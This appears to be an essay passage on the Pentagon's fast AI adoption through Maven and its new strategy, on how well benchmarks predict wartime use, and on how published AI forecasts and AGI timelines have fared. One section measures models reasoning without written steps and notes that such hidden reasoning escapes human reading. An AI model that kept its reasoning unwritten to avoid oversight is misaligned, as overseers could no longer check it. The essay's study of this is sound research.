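The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memo dated January 9. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, lists the memo's main requirements. The military should be able to use new AI models within 30 days of their public release. Officials must report monthly on how quickly the strategy's leading projects put AI into use. A board can waive rules not written into law, including those on testing. Hegseth said of such rules, "we are blowing up these barriers", in remarks that Air University published.

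Like the numbers from the Iran war, the strategy's monthly measures are about speed. Stanley defends this focus by saying that slow programs have often delivered equipment that was already obsolete, which also gets people killed. He told Breaking Defense's reporters and others at a conference that his office tests its algorithms diligently and wants people and machines to catch each other's mistakes. The office may well have good results that are classified.

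Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed. They object that the Pentagon has not expanded its ability to evaluate what it adopts. On May 1 it raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff or test facilities. It had also promised first demonstrations of its leading projects by July, which would have given the public some evidence of whether they worked. It missed the deadline and has not explained the projects' status.

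The same gap exists in ordinary office work. Rogelberg (2026) reports in Fortune that the Pentagon says its use of AI is growing rapidly, but that the quality of the resulting work is still unclear.

### Whether a general benchmark predicts performance in war

A tester could answer this by scoring many models on a general benchmark and on a realistic military task, then checking whether the same models did well on both. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for Maven.

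Kane and Chaudhry cite a general test called HalluLens, on which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. These results are a good reason to test a model before relying on it, but a poor estimate of Claude's error rate in Maven. The test dates from early 2025, and Claude's work in Maven includes summarizing documents it is given, which is easier than recalling facts.

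A benchmark can also cover foreign policy without measuring how good a model's decisions are. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI, tested seven models on 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama 3.1 model recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Models often recommended milder actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

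Those differences matter to anyone who asks a model for advice in a crisis, though newer models have replaced all seven. But most of the scenarios have no agreed right answer. A model that always advised restraint would look safe on such a test, even though its advice might be disastrous in a crisis where restraint encouraged an attack.

Stanley's history of Maven suggests another reason for doubt. He told Congress that good vision models had not been enough, because analysts were still moving information by hand between eight disconnected screens. In his account, the breakthrough came when engineers worked alongside users and redesigned the whole process. If he is right, much of Maven's value comes from things no test of a model can measure, and a military with a better process could outperform one with a slightly stronger model.

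Opponents also change the conditions in which targeting systems operate. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. According to Stanley, Iran fired drones and missiles at commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. Benchmarks don't account for the loss of the computers that a system needs to run.

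Data on future enemies are also scarce. The Pentagon plans regional computing centers to adapt models to local conditions, and one of Stanley's examples is the different military equipment in the Indo-Pacific. So a model that reliably recognizes Iranian launchers may need new training to recognize Chinese ones, for which the United States has no wartime images.

Finally, wars are rare, and the 13,000 strikes on Iran shared one enemy, one region and one season, so they are closer to one long test than to 13,000 independent ones. Analysts could use them to measure Maven's error rate in that campaign quite precisely and still learn little about a war with China. Biddle's study of the 1991 war against Iraq raised the same difficulty.

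### Does use in war set AI apart from SDI?

A defender of AI can reasonably answer that Maven has passed a test SDI never faced, that of wartime use. All American combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, now use it. During the Iran campaign, classified use rose by 89 percent from one month to the next. Officers running a war were unlikely to keep using software that wasted their time when they had older methods available.

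This is strong evidence that Maven is useful, and it rules out a failure in which the promised technology never arrives. Maven also had a much easier job than Reagan's missile shield, for reasons unrelated to scaling laws or benchmarks. The shield had to stop nearly every warhead, whereas a targeting system can be valuable even if analysts discard many of its suggestions.

Heavy use of Maven is weaker evidence that the results were good. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial also chose to use AI and believed it saved them time, but it slowed them down. Commanders can see that a target list takes minutes instead of hours, but they may not learn for months that one of the buildings on it was a school.

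Network-centric warfare is a closer precedent than SDI, and a more awkward one for the defender. Its equipment also helped in real battles, and its proponents also pointed to a quick success against a weaker state. Maven does much of what Admiral Owens wanted in the 1990s by joining sensors, commanders and weapons in one shared picture. CSIS describes Maven as a core part of the Pentagon's current plan for linking its forces, and notes that in April 2025 government auditors found the Pentagon still had no way to track that plan's progress toward definite goals. If Maven did change the war in Iran, believers in the RMA can claim credit as reasonably as people who expect AGI.

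The government's new term for AI makes these claims harder to distinguish. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that federal agencies have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, but the official term also covers programs that draw yellow boxes around trucks. A forecast of superintelligence by 2027 could therefore be correct under the government's definition even if the AI the forecaster meant does not exist by then.

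## Forecasts drawn from the trend lines and how they turned out

A forecast that a model will score 85 percent on a named test by August is much easier to check than a forecast of superintelligence. Published forecasts with a figure and a date are also the fairest test of the reply's third premise, that AI's trends have predicted later results, because forecasters have to choose a curve before the results are in instead of fitting one afterward.

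### Grading the forecasts

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so this was not a skeptical group. The scenario "AI 2027", which Lindsay distrusts, contains many figures that anyone can check, and its creators graded their own predictions in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores predictions by experts, professional forecasters, company leaders and Todd.

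The table adds forecasts from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Ajeya Cotra, and a study called Think Fast. The time horizons are METR's, at 50 percent success, except in the Think Fast row.

| Forecast | Made | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Survey: 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | 80.9% | Too high |
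| Survey: 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking, by the end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | 82% | Too low |
| Survey: $16 billion annualized revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Around January 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| "AI 2027": 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | April 2025 | 74.5% | Too high |
| Greenblatt: an 8-hour horizon plausible by August 2025 | Early 2025 | About 2.3 hours | Too high |
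| Greenblatt: a doubling every 170 days, or about 15 hours by November 2026 | August 2025 | About 40 hours | Too low |
| Cotra: a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | About 40 hours by November | Too low |
| Think Fast: 7 minutes without written reasoning by 2028 | 2026, from data up to April | Probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026 | Too low |
| AI researchers: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | December 2024 | November 2026 | About 28 years too late |

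The survey's answers on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified were better than they may look. Models scored 2 percent on FrontierMath when the survey opened, and 24 percent once OpenAI announced its o3 model. A forecast of no further change would have been far off.

"AI 2027" forecast a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid 2025, which was too high, but sources disagree about by how much. In a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), one of the scenario's creators said that "mid 2025" meant the end of August. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, gives Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 74.5 percent at that point. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gives the same model 80 percent and adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82 percent in late September, which makes the forecast look close. The higher scores probably come from runs with extra computing. The AI Futures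 Project's stricter assessment is more convincing because the project was judging its own forecast. The record was still only 80.9 percent in February 2026, so even by the more generous count, models reached 85 percent many months late.

Greenblatt saw good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but an 8-hour horizon was only one possibility he took seriously, so missing it is a smaller error than missing a median forecast. By August he thought such fast progress unlikely and cut his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to 15 percent. He then expected the horizon to double every 170 days, but progress soon exceeded that rate.

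Cotra's forecast went out of date even faster. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. Two more doublings would have brought it to 20 hours. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours in case the recent faster pace continued, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called the forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed over 100 hours instead. Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* quotes METR's next estimate, which was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

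The 40 hours that METR reported in November is at the top of Cotra's first range and well short of the second guess. The first miss is also smaller than it looks, because going from 24 to 40 hours takes less than three months if horizons double every 3.6 months.

### Reasoning without written steps

Models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Think Fast measured how well they do without this, which matters for safety because people can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. The paper's median forecast was that the time horizon for such answers could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

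*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports on tests of OpenAI's new model in September 2026. Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 tests, which left too few hard tasks to measure its time horizon properly. Using only the real short-answer tasks, the researchers estimated a horizon of 2.5 hours, with a margin of error too wide to be useful. When they added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every one, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes. When they instead removed the tests on which results hardly varied, it was 9 minutes.

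All three figures are above 7 minutes, so Astra probably passed the 2028 mark more than a year early. It is much less clear whether it has passed the 30-minute mark. AISI, the British institute, also estimated 30 minutes, but only for mathematics. On the individual tests that still gave a usable result, the typical horizon was 2 or 3 minutes. Those tests exclude the ones Astra found easiest, so they understate its ability.

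### The claims of "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner's essay of June 2024 is harder to grade because several of its predictions don't specify a test. One was that models would outpace college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) cites scores of about 83 percent on GDPval, a benchmark of such work, and about 80 percent on SWE-bench Pro. But many of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are faulty, and the best AI agents still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A grader could therefore pass or fail the prediction depending on the test chosen. The scorecard says it reads ambiguous claims as a careful person would have in 2024, and it marks only one of the essay's claims "Wrong".

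Aschenbrenner's essay forecasts that compute will grow by half an order of magnitude a year, but outsiders don't have enough information to check this. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. If so, the largest runs have grown more slowly than the essay forecast, though the group calls its uncertainty extremely wide. The deadline for the essay's central claim, about models doing an AI researcher's job, is 2027.

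### Which way the errors point

Some AI forecasts were too high in 2025, but Todd finds that almost everyone expected too little progress over the 18 months to October 2026. If the forecasts had been mostly hype, they would have tended to be too high. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions, were among those who expected the slowest progress, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen.

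Revenue also exceeded forecasts, and companies can't inflate it by training on leaked test questions, as they can with benchmark scores. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two passed $100 billion by July. Even "AI 2027" projected annual revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Sales don't show that customers got their money's worth, but buyers have not lost interest over the past two years, contrary to what some skeptics expected.

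Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many people, including Todd, predicted a figure between the old trend and the new one. People also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Going from 10 to 20 percent is about as big a step as going from 2 to 4 percent on the curve that these scores tend to follow.

These misses are related, because a forecaster who bet on the slower trend would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue all at once. A long list of low forecasts may therefore amount to one mistake about the pace of AI. People relying on these trends knew that models would improve, but they often misjudged the timing by months, and sometimes by more than a year.

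The least accurate forecast in the table came from expert intuition rather than a trend line. More than a thousand AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, less than two years after the survey. This is only one example, but it suggests that even a rough trend line is better than expert intuition alone.

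Changes to the tests make the forecasts harder to grade. Todd, writing in August 2025 or later, forecast a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The score was 94 percent by September, but Epoch had repaired the test in between, which would have raised scores even if the models had not improved. In November 2026, METR likewise used new tasks rather than the ones Cotra had in mind.

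"AI 2027" has a similar problem, because its published graph of time horizons at 80 percent reliability contained an error. Progress in 2025 ran at 66 percent of the published curve's pace, but at 104 percent of the pace in a central version of the model behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project reported both figures, but a skeptic can fairly hold it to the curve it published. Across all the scenario's numbers, the group judged that events were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted speed.

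### From a score to AGI

Predicting benchmark scores accurately doesn't show that someone's forecast for AGI is right. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 predicted scores about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch points to Eli Lifland, one of the people behind "AI 2027", and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about what high scores mean.

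Forecasters who want to turn a time horizon into a date have to decide how long a horizon is enough, and researchers have considered very different answers. Cotra suggests that many months-long software projects may be bundles of shorter tasks. In the extreme case, AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, though Cotra doubts that this would fully work. Greenblatt expects AI research to speed up substantially once the horizon reaches around one month. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one. His milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

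The best models had an 80 percent horizon of about 1.5 hours in early 2026. Assuming a working year of 2,000 hours and steady doubling from February 2026, the choice of threshold gives these dates:

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | One every 4 months | One every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 5.7 | Early 2028 | Autumn 2028 |
| One working month | 6.8 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 |
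| One working year | 10.4 | Summer 2029 | Late 2030 |
| Three working years | 12.0 | Early 2030 | Summer 2031 |

Changing the threshold alone moves the date by about two years in the faster column and almost three in the slower one. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, earlier than the table would give, because his model allows progress to accelerate. He had just shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, a change that could be checked against METR's data. He had also changed the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, but no measurement could show that one year was the right length.

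By August the group was looking for other methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. This speedup is closer to what they want to predict, but outsiders have much less data on it.

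Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on an earlier essay, "What 2026 Looks Like". According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the essay could pass for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. It mostly extended familiar trends, but forecasters have no past trend to extend for AI that improves itself without human help.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts Anthropic's official forecast, given to the White House in March 2025. Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The deadline is close, but there is no agreed test for "most disciplines", so supporters could cite the Riemann hypothesis to argue that the forecast came true, and critics could cite the Remote Labor Index to argue that it did not.

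### RAND's review

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND in April 2026, reviews the whole field. Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND's staff directed, checked and revised it. The review shows how much forecasts depend on definitions. In one large survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Rewording a question about the same milestone could move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

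Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models had all shifted toward earlier dates. They think this agreement strengthens the case for earlier dates, but it does so only partly, because the people behind all three follow the same news about the same AI models. The review also says that people with similar training often disagree widely when they look at the same data, so better definitions wouldn't end the dispute.

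Almost no AGI forecasts have reached their deadlines, so nobody knows which forecasters to trust. Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that AI would take over all AI research by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, the right figure could still have been 1 percent or 30 percent. Ten separate forecasts of this kind would be better evidence, but AGI can arrive only once under any one definition. The chance that none of the ten events happened would be about 35 percent if each had a 10 percent chance, and about 3 percent if each had a 30 percent chance.

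RAND advises treating forecasts as military planners treat a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues suggest setting concrete triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. This makes good use of the measurements, since a planner can watch for a trigger without knowing when AGI will come. The November results, with tasks of about a working week, suggest that the several-week trigger may not be far off.

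### The range of views in late 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had probably doubled in speed led many people to revise their dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought theirs forward sharply on November 10. Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Erdil gave much later dates in a debate that Patel published on November 27, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revisions but worries that some people are going too far. He also warns that they are often talking about different milestones:

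| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI good enough to replace all of a company's AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI able to take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI that matches the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
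| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2040 comes from these definitions, since automating AI research is a much smaller task than automating everything, and part is real disagreement. Patel cited recent progress in mathematics as a major reason to expect the same in AI research, but results in AI research are often slower and more expensive to check than a proof in Lean.

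The new evidence behind the AI Futures Project's revision was very unlikely under the group's own model. The group calculates from METR's estimates that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times faster. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4 percent even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimates are too high.

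Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model. When they keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, the median date for replacing AI researchers is February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They haven't settled on why the model failed, which is a good reason to be cautious about the dates it now gives. The biggest revision of the year also depends largely on a measurement that outsiders can't check.

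### What reached defense readers

Nine days after that update, Croxton (2026) reported the news to a military audience in the trade publication Defense One. *'I was seriously wrong'* described experts' views that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, and its summary warned of a possible "runaway loop" in AI research. A reader who remembers earlier promises of miracle weapons could easily take that forecast for another one. It has a date but no threshold for what counts as superintelligent, and the federal government now uses "super intelligence" for nearly any AI.

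The confusion also appears in professional journals. *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress* (Gettel, 2026) aims to help readers of The Defence Horizon Journal estimate when AI will cross "the AGI threshold". Its abstract says many experts expect artificial intelligence to arrive by the end of the decade, but presumably means AGI.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed a former Anthropic engineer's warning, made in a widely read post, that companies were racing to build superintelligence that could kill everyone. At a defense conference in September, Michael said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" of such fears, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). He leads the effort to spread AI through the military faster and does not doubt that it works. He disagreed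 with the engineer about what AI would do to the world, which no benchmark score could settle.

### The older programs' forecasts

The best-known claims for SDI and the RMA can't be graded in the same way, because General Abrahamson gave no date for his assurances and Krepinevich didn't say which mission his tenfold gain applied to. In the dispute over laser weapons, the physicists who doubted the program gave the estimate that included a timeframe.

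Officials did make narrower forecasts that could be checked, such as the Army's first cost estimate for Future Combat Systems, which was far too low. Program offices routinely produce schedules and cost estimates, so the budget papers of both eras probably contain many more. A historian could collect them and grade the officials the way Epoch graded its 421 forecasters.

A fair comparison would match these estimates with forecasts of benchmark scores, and Reagan's promise of a shield with forecasts of AGI. Forecasts of benchmark scores have a good record, but nobody has compiled the older programs' record for comparison. Forecasts of AGI have dates, which Reagan's promise lacked, but most of those dates have not yet arrived.
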